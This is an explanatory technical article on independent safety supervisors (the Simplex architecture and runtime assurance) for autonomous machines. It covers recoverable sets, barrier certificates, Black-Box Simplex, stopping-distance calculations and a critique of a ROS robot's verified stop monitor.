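# Independent, modular safety supervisors for autonomous systems: separate hardware and adaptation to changing conditions

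## What is a safety supervisor, and what are its parts?

A safety supervisor is a module that monitors an autonomous machine while it runs and overrides the machine's main controller before harm occurs. Engineers add one when they cannot verify the main controller well enough to trust it alone, usually because it contains a neural network or because its software is too complex to analyse. The supervisor only limits what the controller can do to the machine and its surroundings, so it can be much simpler than the controller.

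In commercial aviation, developers must deal with any dangerous failure that is more likely than "extremely improbable". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites the threshold as a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone will not show that a system meets this threshold, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log a billion hours. For a simple control law, mathematical proof can provide the missing evidence. Researchers have also proved properties of some neural networks, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that such controllers are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

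Neural networks also bring failures of their own. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong outputs for objects missing from the training data, deliberate image changes that no human would notice but that cause confident errors, and computing times that vary too much for a control loop with a fixed deadline. The problem also extends beyond software. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a hospital pump that lets a patient release morphine by pressing a button. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, even though nobody can verify the patient's behavior.

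### One command, from sensor to motor

A working machine shows the parts most clearly. Nesti and colleagues fitted a small wheeled rover with a supervisor and ran it in the corridors of their laboratory in Pisa. Every 100 milliseconds, a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, produces a cloud of points. Software discards the points above the rover's height of half a metre and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

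Those three numbers go to the *primary controller*, the capable but unverified part that normally runs the machine. In the rover, it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which the team trained by trial and error in simulation. It outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. Without a supervisor, that command would go straight to the motors.

In this rover, the network's command goes first to the supervisor, which consists of a *monitor*, a *decision module* and a *fallback controller*. The monitor compares the three distances with the boundaries of three nested safety zones. The decision module determines whose command reaches the actuators. If no wall or obstacle lies inside any zone, it lets the network's command through unchanged. Otherwise, the fallback controller caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and at 1 metre per second in the next.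 In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a human operator must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

The rover also carried a camera, which separate code running alongside the network used to recognise a marker at the end of the course. The network itself did not use the camera. The team did not give the images to the supervisor either, because lighting and perspective distort them and because LiDAR distances can be interpreted without learned software. However, the network and the supervisor share the LiDAR, so a fault in it would give both bad data.

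When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, the team imitated a cyber-attack by doubling the network's output. Normally the network cannot command more than 1 metre per second, so the speed caps never take effect. With the output doubled, the caps limited the rover's speed in the bends and on a straight where it had begun to weave, and the rover still finished the 20-metre course without a collision or a stop. These few runs in one corridor show that the mechanism works, but they do not give a failure rate.

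The team had to compromise on the side zones because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious boundaries would have repeatedly stopped the rover needlessly. An unnecessary stop is a *false intervention*, and a failure to act when action is necessary is a *missed intervention*. Wider zones cause more false interventions and fewer missed ones, so every supervisor designer has to balance the two.

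The monitor, decision module and fallback controller are functions that can share a physical component. In the rover, a single program performs all three. Hobbs and colleagues list them separately but add that a designer may place them on one component or several.

### Switching, correcting, stopping

A supervisor can intervene by handing the machine to another controller, by changing the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires, or by stopping the machine.

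Nesti and colleagues demonstrated *switching* on a motor-driven pendulum that a neural network keeps balanced upright. Every two milliseconds, the monitor computes an index that is 0 when the pendulum is at rest upright and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still restore balance. When the index reaches 1, the fallback, a simple linear controller, takes over. The network regains control only after the index drops below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from alternating many times a second. When somebody pushed the pendulum in the experiment, the network's response drove it further towards falling, the fallback controller rebalanced it, and the network resumed control.

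*Correction* keeps the primary controller in charge and changes only the unsafe part of its command. The supervisor solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i(x)\,u + b_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the primary controller requests, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the actuators, $U$ is the range the actuators can deliver, and $x$ is the state of the machine. The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ come from a model of how the machine moves, and any command that satisfies the inequalities keeps the machine within its safe states. If the inequalities currently permit an acceleration of at most 0.2, a request for 0.1 passes unchanged and a request for 1 is reduced to 0.2. A switching supervisor might respond to the second request with full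 braking. The rover's speed caps are a cruder version of this method.

Correction needs more computation than switching and relies more heavily on the model. Sources disagree about whether it is also smoother. Hobbs and colleagues say it eliminates chatter, the abrupt jumps in command that wear out actuators and jolt passengers, and they associate chatter with switching. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter among the drawbacks of correction. They may both be right, because a correction that varies smoothly in theory can still oscillate when a computer recalculates it only at intervals.

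*Stopping* is a switch to a fallback controller that only halts the machine. It is named separately because it ends the task and a person often has to restart the machine. It also requires a *safe state*, a condition in which the machine can remain without unacceptable risk. A ground robot or a hovering drone can usually come to rest. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding path for it, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A car can stop safely on the hard shoulder of a motorway but not in the middle lane.

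### From safe upgrades to learned controllers

The arrangement goes back to the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s to solve a different problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved a production process and proved the improvement on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had taken the whole process down.

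The standard protection of the time, in which several computers ran identical software and voted on the output, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox, and they resolved it by no longer requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may issue quite different commands provided that both meet the safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. A trusted controller can then stand by while a new one runs, and take over if the new one drives the plant towards danger. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. The team reported that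 these changes could improve control but not worsen it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose a system has a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that somebody has. The fast program can reorder the list, but it can't add, delete or change any item. The system then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the system uses the slow program, so the answer is right whatever the fast program does. Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. The supervisor can instead check whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command and, if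 so, allow it, even if it is a poor command.

An early paper, *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions* (Ferreira and Krogh, 1998), used neural networks in the supervisor, as part of the rule that selects a controller. Today, the network commonly drives and conventional code supervises it. The original logic still applies because it never depended on what was inside the primary controller. The fallback doesn't have to match the primary controller's abilities or be able to finish the journey. It only has to maintain or recover safety by simple, verified means, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

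In 1995, Sha and colleagues expected engineers to relax the runtime checks as a new component proved reliable. A learned controller may never reach that point, and each retraining produces a new unverified component, so the supervisor is now a permanent part of the system.

The idea acquired other names as it spread. Aviation engineers call it *runtime assurance*, which means keeping a system safe by checking and correcting it during operation instead of verifying all of it beforehand. Barron Associates, an engineering firm working for the US Air Force, traced its own version to Simplex in a 2014 poster. The primary controller can be a person here too. For example, the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In chemical plants and refineries, the nearest equivalent is the *safety instrumented function*, in which a sensor, a logic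 unit and a device such as a shut-off valve bring the process to a safe state when, for example, the pressure passes a limit. It typically intervenes by stopping the process. Makers of road vehicles use the terms *monitor* and *checker*, the latter from designs in which a "doer" plans the path and a "checker" accepts or rejects it. The scope of "supervisor" also varies. In *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, Kloos and Majumdar use it for the process that checks and switches, but not for the fallback controller.

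### A separate module, separate hardware, and reconfiguration

"Independent" can mean that a supervisor is a separate module, that it runs on separate hardware, or, more loosely, that engineers can reconfigure it without changing the rest of the machine. A supervisor can have any one of these properties without the others, and each protects against a different problem.

The Pisa rover's supervisor is a separate module, but it does not have separate hardware or adapt to changing conditions. It has its own code and a narrow task, so engineers can examine it apart from the network. Both run on one chip, where a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, gives each its own processor cores and memory. Nesti and colleagues chose this design because a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption. The speed caps are fixed values that the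 team found by experiment on the slippery corridor floor.

Three computers that run identical copies of one controller and vote on the output have separate hardware but no supervisor. They can survive the failure of one processor but not a design error in the controller, because every copy contains it, as Sha and colleagues pointed out. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the same warning about learned components, where such shared faults are common.

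A warehouse robot with a single control program that lowers the robot's speed limit when the floor is wet is an example of reconfiguration alone. The robot adapts to its operating conditions, but one bug in that program could disable the speed limit along with everything else.

Designers can combine these properties. Sha proposed putting the simple, verified part on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task, so that a fault in the operating system cannot reach it. This puts a separate module on separate hardware but does not help it adapt to changing conditions. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds to commands, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. Separate hardware does not solve this problem if the supervisor still relies on a model of the undamaged machine.

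Jäger and colleagues combine a separate module with adaptability. Their supervisor for mobile robots has several fallback controllers. During operation, it determines which states are safe in the current context and switches between the fallbacks to recover well while restricting the primary controller as little as possible. None of this requires a second computer. A supervisor can also be reconfigured without changing its safety limits. The Software Engineering Institute's second prototype, a group of three computers, could drop to two or one while running, but this changed only the number of machines doing the checking.

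## How does a supervisor know when it must intervene?

A supervisor that waits until the machine breaks a safety limit acts too late, because brakes have limited force and cannot stop a moving machine instantly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but nothing can prevent the collision. The supervisor therefore has to check whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from its present state onwards.

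The states that pass this test form the *recoverable set*. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the fallback controller can take over there and keep the machine safe indefinitely. The set depends on both the fallback and the machine. Stronger brakes enlarge it, and a fallback that can steer around the wall as well as brake may enlarge it too. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set that any controller could achieve within the actuators' limits. A fallback simple enough to verify will often cover only part of that kernel.

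### Checking each command before release

Suppose that the machine starts in a recoverable state and that the supervisor examines every command before the actuators receive it. The supervisor releases the primary controller's command only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\text{Reach}_{\le\eta}(x,u)\cap\mathcal{U}=\emptyset \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Reach}_{=\eta}(x,u)\subseteq\mathcal{R}$$

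Here $x$ is the current state, $u$ the proposed command, $\eta$ the control period (the time until the next command), $\mathcal{U}$ the set of unsafe states and $\mathcal{R}$ the recoverable set. The first condition rules out any unsafe state during the period. The second requires every state the machine might be in at the end of the period to be recoverable. If either condition fails, the fallback controller takes over.

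Safety then follows by induction. The first state is recoverable by assumption, and each recoverable state leads to another. Either the primary controller's command passed the check, which requires the next state to be recoverable, or the fallback is acting from a recoverable state and so leads only to states from which it can continue. In both cases, the machine reaches the next state without passing through an unsafe one. The argument does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so the machine would be just as safe with a network that produced random numbers as with a good one, although the fallback would be in control most of the time.

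The argument depends on the model that predicts the next state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is void when the real machine deviates significantly from this model. One remedy is a model with bounded uncertainty, which predicts a range of next states for each command. The supervisor can then allow a command only if every state in that range is recoverable. Sensing must also be good enough to identify the current state, and if the readings fit several states, the supervisor must check them all.

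Delay must also have a known upper limit. In *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, Wintz and Sanfelice simulated a controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan its next moves. When each solution arrived instantly, the system moved along the edge of a forbidden region without entering it. Small random delays pushed it inside. When a supervisor switched to a certified controller near the edge, the system stayed out despite the delays.

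### How far ahead a robot must brake

Consider a ground robot driving towards a fixed obstacle, with a fallback controller that only brakes. Let $v$ be its speed, $a$ its braking deceleration and $T$ the total delay, which includes the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation, the communication and the response of the brakes. The robot covers $vT$ before it starts to slow down and $v^2/(2a)$ while braking, so the supervisor must intervene while the obstacle is still at least this far away:

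$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration $a$ of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance $d$ is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres. At twice the speed it is 4.8 metres, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. A wet floor also lengthens the distance, because it reduces $a$.

This calculation assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay. If the primary controller accelerates the robot at 1 metre per second squared until the brakes engage, the robot covers 0.42 metres in that time and reaches 2.2 metres per second. It then needs 1.21 metres to stop, which brings $d$ to 1.63 metres. At the initial speed, another 20 milliseconds of communication delay adds only about 4 centimetres to the original 1.4 metres.

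The time between checks is part of $T$, because a dangerous change may occur just after a check, but it can be overlooked. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* includes that interval explicitly in its switching rules for drones, which Slagel, White and colleagues proved with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. In one case, a drone follows another, and the fallback slows the follower to a minimum speed if it gets too close. While constructing the proof, the team found that it holds only if the interval is no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum.

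Their second case shows how the rule changes when the fallback does something other than brake. Two drones approach each other head-on, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. The supervisor may leave the primary controller in charge while the gap exceeds

$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the required separation, $V_{\max}$ each drone's top speed, $\tau$ the interval between checks and $A$ the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time it takes to move a distance $D$ to the side, and meanwhile the drones close at up to $2V_{\max}$. For a separation of 10 metres, a top speed of 10 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, the gap must exceed 52 metres.

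### Computing the set in advance

A short formula works for the braking robot because only its speed and its distance from the obstacle matter. For a machine with more complicated motion, engineers can simulate the fallback controller from many starting states and record where it succeeds.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this for a parcel-delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path, because the pavement is about two metres wide. The fallback steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The team chose 21 distances from the path, 63 headings and 9 positions between waypoints, and ran every combination on 100 random paths, for 1,190,700 simulations in total. They counted a run as a success if the robot came within 10 centimetres of the path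 and stayed there for at least 1.5 seconds.

The team placed the boundary of the recoverable set at the nearest failures. When the robot started from a state inside this boundary, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, it can move 0.05 metres in one control period, so the team subtracted that distance to get a switching limit of 0.631 metres. With this margin, the supervisor did not have to predict the next state during operation.

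To test the design, Jäger and colleagues trained a neural network and stopped the training early so that it would drive badly. On a square course, the network alone strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path. With the supervisor, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres, which met the one-metre requirement but exceeded the 0.681 metres predicted by the simulations. They attribute the difference to the course's sharp corners, which were harder than anything in their random paths. The recoverable set is therefore only an estimate, even after more than a million simulations. Finer sampling would help, but every additional state variable multiplies the number of runs.

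### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function $h(x)$ whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. It must be negative in every unsafe state, and while the fallback controller is in charge it must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f\big(x,u_{\text{fb}}(x)\big) + \sigma\big(h(x)\big) \ge 0$$

where $u_{\text{fb}}$ is the fallback's command, $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The first term is the rate of change of $h$. When $h$ has fallen to zero, $\sigma$ is zero too, and the inequality does not let $h$ fall further. A machine that starts with $h$ above zero therefore stays safe under the fallback, and engineers can establish this without computing every state it might pass through.

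For the braking robot at a distance $s$ from the obstacle, a suitable function is $h = s - v^2/(2a)$, the distance that would remain after a full stop. Under full braking, both terms shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. When the robot is 1.4 metres from the obstacle and moving at 2 metres per second, $h$ is 0.4 metres. If it holds that speed, $h$ reaches zero after 0.2 seconds, just as the brakes engage.

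Finding such a function for a real machine is the difficult part. Damare and colleagues used an optimisation method that handles only motion described by polynomials, and a second method that trains a neural network as a candidate for $h$ and then verifies it. Their own contribution, *Barrier-based Simplex*, automatically derives a switching rule from a certificate that engineers already have. In every control period the supervisor estimates what $h$ would be one period later if it released the proposed command:

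$$\hat h(x,u) = h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^{i}$$

The supervisor uses a Taylor expansion to predict a future value from the present value and its derivatives. It subtracts $\lambda(u)$, the largest error the prediction could contain, and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the machine could leave the range of states for which $\lambda(u)$ is valid before the next check. Damare and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule remains safe. Evaluating a polynomial takes far less computation than working out all reachable states in every cycle.

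They tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The supervisor had to keep the solar unit's voltage within 3 per cent of 480 volts, and it made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. To find out how early it would intervene, the team used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the supervisor intervened after 127.4 steps, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have passed the limit at 130.2. The controller pushed the voltage up in the same steady way in every run, however, so the result is little guide to the margin when commands change abruptly.

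In a second test, the team looked for small changes in the input that would make the trained network issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, they found eight, six and five such cases in three versions of the microgrid. All of them led to a violation when the network acted alone, but the supervisor prevented every violation. The supervisor never intervened in 100 ordinary runs of each version, and the network brought the voltage to its target faster than the fallback did. In the simplest version, the network took 67.5 milliseconds and the fallback took 102.3.

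Wintz and Sanfelice criticise a barrier-certificate Simplex design of this kind as too conservative, because it uses the fastest change found anywhere in the permitted range even when the machine is changing slowly. The three-step margin seems to contradict them, but it is small partly because the control period is short. The allowance for movement between checks is proportional to that period, so a robot that decides every 100 milliseconds would need an allowance about 31 times as large for the same rates of change. The criticism would apply more strongly to such a robot.

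The 2022 method also required an exact model and could not handle a battery that changed between charging and discharging during a run. A 2025 extension, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, covers approximate models, if engineers know a bound on the error, and machines that change between modes. In its tests, the supervisor still switched an average of only a few control periods before a violation.

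### Checking a stored plan

Precomputed sets and barrier certificates need a fallback controller that engineers have analysed beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs.

In *Black-Box Simplex*, the primary controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller extends it into a sequence meant to end safely, for example with a car parked at the roadside. The decision module then simulates the whole sequence. If the machine would remain safe throughout, and would stay safe if the last command were repeated forever, the decision module stores the sequence and sends its first command to the actuators. Otherwise, it discards the proposal and sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. It also uses the stored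 sequence if a controller crashes or the simulation takes too long.

The safety proof is again an induction, but over sequences instead of states. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so the machine always has a safe one to follow. The fallback controller can make mistakes, or can be a neural network, because the decision module rejects unsafe sequences. The proof holds only if the decision module never accepts an unsafe sequence, the model of the machine is accurate and includes the disturbances it may encounter, and the machine starts with a permanently safe sequence. For a robot at rest, staying still is such a sequence.

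A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the supervisor lets all of the primary controller's commands through if each one leaves the machine recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. Real fallbacks and decision modules will fall short of the last two conditions, which will cause false interventions.

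The first case study simulated robots that start on a circle and swap places with the robots opposite them. Both controllers used an optimiser that the team had deliberately cut short, so that it sometimes returned unsafe commands. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the new plan ten times and used the stored one. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a minimum of 1.7. For seven robots, a separate check that allowed for sensor noise or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

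The second case study used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed to consider only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to maintain a separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the supervised aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart by flying in a pattern roughly like a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

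In both studies, the decision module predicted motion with the same kind of model that generated it, so the experiments could not test what happens when the model is wrong. Computing time may also be a problem. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor handled fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Faster code or several processors would allow longer predictions.

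### Returning control to the primary controller

After an intervention, the supervisor has to decide when the primary controller may resume. The pendulum has two widely separated thresholds, an arrangement engineers call hysteresis.

Wintz and Sanfelice apply separate thresholds to the barrier function $h$ and to its rate of change. In one of their examples, where positive values of $h$ are safe, the fallback takes over when $h$ is 0.1 or less and would not rise faster than 0.1 per second under the primary controller. The primary controller regains control when $h$ reaches 1, or when it would raise $h$ by at least 1 per second. The second condition allows an early return if the primary controller would steer the system away from danger.

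They also prove that some minimum time passes between switches as long as the machine's state stays within bounds. That minimum can differ from run to run, and it could be shorter than one cycle of the supervisor's processor. To guarantee the same minimum for every run, the designer has to set the thresholds far enough apart, given how fast the state can move between them.

In Damare and colleagues' design, the supervisor returns control to the primary controller when $h$ is large enough to last for $m$ control periods at its present rate of change and the state is far enough from the edges of its permitted range. After the attacks on the simplest microgrid, the fallback kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 steps with $m$ set to 2, 3 and 4. They chose this rule by judgement and did not prove that it prevents rapid switching. They say the rule does not affect safety, but their decision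 logic uses it alone to decide when to return control. The logic tests commands against the switching rule only while the primary controller is already in charge, so it releases the first command after a return without that test. For the induction argument to cover every step, the supervisor would have to test that command too.

A fixed waiting time is a simpler way to decide when to hand back control. The delivery robot's fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it needed to return to the path in the simulations used to set the switching limit. Slagel and colleagues instead prove a condition for handing back control: the supervisor may do so only in a state where its own monitor would leave the primary controller in charge. In the head-on example, this holds once the other drone has passed and is more than the required separation behind.

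In Black-Box Simplex, the primary controller regains control as soon as a new sequence passes the check, so control can alternate from one step to the next. The machine remains safe, but smooth motion would require adding a delay or a second threshold.

### What a wider margin costs

In the braking robot example, a wider margin prevents a missed intervention but can cause unnecessary ones. If the supervisor intervenes at 1.4 metres and the primary controller accelerates during the delay, the robot hits the obstacle at almost 1 metre per second. The intervention comes too late to prevent the harm, so it is in effect a missed one. A threshold of 1.63 metres prevents the collision. But if the primary controller normally drives at 2 metres per second until the robot is 1.5 metres away, then brakes and stops half a metre short, the wider threshold would interrupt this safe manoeuvre every time.

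A supervisor can avoid part of this trade-off by checking the primary controller's command as well as the system's state. It then needs the longer distance only when the controller commands acceleration. Barrier-based Simplex works this way, but it requires a calculation in every cycle.

False interventions can cancel the benefit of the better controller. On the square course, Jäger and colleagues' fully trained network averaged 0.730 metres per second on its own but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. Supervision kept the robot safe, within 0.708 metres of the path, but cut its average speed to 0.492 metres per second, barely above the 0.490 that the fallback averaged alone. The team attributes this slowdown to the cautious estimate of the recoverable set and the long wait before control returns to the network. On a gently curving course, where the supervisor rarely if ever had to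 step in, the network kept its normal speed.

In the F-16 study's four-aircraft test, the collision-avoidance networks alone made wide detours that kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex allowed a narrower margin, so the aircraft flew much closer to their intended straight lines, with a smallest separation of 1,600 feet. It intervenes only when the simulated plan would break the separation limit, so the limit has to include any allowance for errors in the model. Mehmood and colleagues set the limit at 1,500 feet, well above the 500 feet that usually defines a near mid-air collision.

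## How is a supervisor specified, verified and tested in practice?

A correct switching distance only protects people if the software applies it correctly, so engineers write the safety rule in a form that a tool can check, build a program that follows it, and test the program on the machine. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) documents these steps for one rule on one robot, in enough detail to see what each step proves.

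The robot is a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled research vehicle intended for routine inspection at a UK nuclear site. Its primary controller is standard navigation software for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels. The software estimates the robot's position on a map from LiDAR scans, plans a path around obstacles and issues velocity commands. It works with probabilistic estimates, and sensor noise or a wrong position estimate can lead to an unsafe movement, even though the software contains no neural network.

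### From a requirement to a formula

An earlier hazard analysis had produced the requirement that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. Benjumea and colleagues made it specific: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must "stop immediately". They then entered the rule in FRET, a tool that accepts requirements in restricted English and translates them into logic. The result was

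$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{too\_close} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stopped})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later time". Whenever "too close" is true, "stopped" must eventually be true.

The word "immediately" was lost in this step. FRET can express deadlines, but the verification tool the team used next cannot, so they accepted FRET's default, "eventually". A robot that stopped ten minutes after detecting the obstacle would satisfy the formula, even if it had hit the obstacle first. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave real-time checking to future work. Some notations include time from the start, such as RoboSim, which lets engineers attach time budgets and deadlines to a robot's behaviour, as *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim* explains.

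### A program with one plan

The monitor has two parts. The first is a small Java program that finds the shortest distance in each LiDAR scan and reports "too close" if it is below 0.05 metres. The second is a software agent, written in the Gwendolen language, that chooses actions based on stored facts called beliefs. Its only plan is to send a stop signal and add the belief "stopped" when the belief "too close" appears.

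The team verified the agent with a *model checker*, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program and either confirms a property or produces an execution that violates it. This model checker runs the agent's actual code but cannot run the real surroundings, so the team replaced the LiDAR with an artificial environment that supplies beliefs at random. The check proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it later believes that it has stopped.

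This property is about beliefs. The plan adds the belief "stopped" immediately after sending the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped turning, so the property would hold even on a robot with broken brakes. Benjumea and colleagues state that the proof does not cover perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators.

In the printed excerpt of the artificial environment's code, the random choice can add the belief "stopped" but never "too close". If the full environment works the same way, the model checker never exercised the agent's only plan, and any rule about what follows "too close" is trivially true because "too close" never occurs.

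An engineer could check a one-plan program almost as well by reading it, and Benjumea and colleagues concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job as the program. They chose these tools with harder tasks in mind, such as guiding the robot back to a door after a fault. An agent for that task would need several plans that could interfere with one another, so exhaustive checking would be more useful.

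### Replacing the velocity command

The decision module is a separate Python node between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards velocity commands unchanged. After a stop signal, the fallback controller takes over, which consists only of sending a velocity of zero.

To verify this node, the team rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove stated conditions for every possible input. Dafny proved that the output is zero whenever a stop request is active, whatever the navigation command, and that otherwise the output equals that command.

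The proof applies to the Dafny model, which the team wrote by hand and which leaves out the sending and receiving of messages. In the model, the zero goes out only when the next navigation command arrives, so the proof does not cover a navigation program that crashes while the robot is moving. The model also differs from the written description, which allows the robot to move again once no new stop signals arrive. The model keeps the robot stopped until a message withdraws the request.

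Neither proof covers a failure of the agent. The node forwards commands unless it receives a stop signal, so if the agent crashes or its connection breaks, the robot continues without supervision. If the node instead required a regular "safe to move" message from the agent, the robot would stop in these cases, but a lost message would also cause a false intervention.

### How fast can the robot go with a 5-centimetre threshold?

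The requirement contains a distance but no speed, although the stopping distance depends on speed. Benjumea and colleagues do not report the robot's delay or deceleration. With the values used earlier for the braking robot, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the highest speed $v$ at which the robot can stop within 5 centimetres satisfies

$$0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{4} = 0.05$$

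The solution is a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second, at which the robot covers 4 centimetres during the delay and 1 centimetre while braking. At 0.5 metres per second, it would need 16 centimetres to stop. Removing the delay would raise the limit only to 0.45 metres per second. The manufacturer AgileX Robotics' product page, *SCOUT MINI*, gives a maximum speed of 10 kilometres per hour, or about 2.8 metres per second, and elsewhere lists a speed of 1.5 metres per second. Even at the lower speed, the robot would need 86 centimetres to stop.

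The LiDAR may also be unsuitable for such a short distance. Benjumea and colleagues do not name the model, but their software reads from a channel named after the manufacturer Velodyne, and the robot's installation guide, AgileX Robotics' *2 Hardware Installation and Electricity*, shows a Velodyne VLP-16 on top of one version of the robot. Clearpath Robotics' *Velodyne Puck* data sheet lists a minimum range of 0.9 metres and an accuracy of plus or minus 3 centimetres for this sensor. If the laboratory robot carried a VLP-16, the sensor could not have reliably measured a 5-centimetre gap. Even a sensor that worked at close range with the same accuracy might report 5 centimetres when the true gap was 2, and a 2-centimetre gap would lower the speed limit to 0.09 metres per second.

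A LiDAR also measures distance from its own position, not from the edge of the robot. Unless software corrects for this, an obstacle touching the bumper can appear farther away than the threshold. The published code excerpt shows no such correction.

### Trials in simulation and in the laboratory

In both sets of trials, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The simulated robot drove through a model of a nuclear waste store. The supervisor stopped it so often that the team changed the planner's settings to keep its paths farther from obstacles, but some stops still occurred. Benjumea and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor was necessary. The stops also show the value of testing the planner and supervisor together, because neither the model checker nor Dafny could have revealed how often the planner would bring the robot too close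 to obstacles.

In the laboratory, the obstacles were cones and barrels. The team moved some of them from their positions on the robot's map before the run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The team does not report the number of trials, the speeds or the final distances, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate or tell how much of the 5 centimetres remained.

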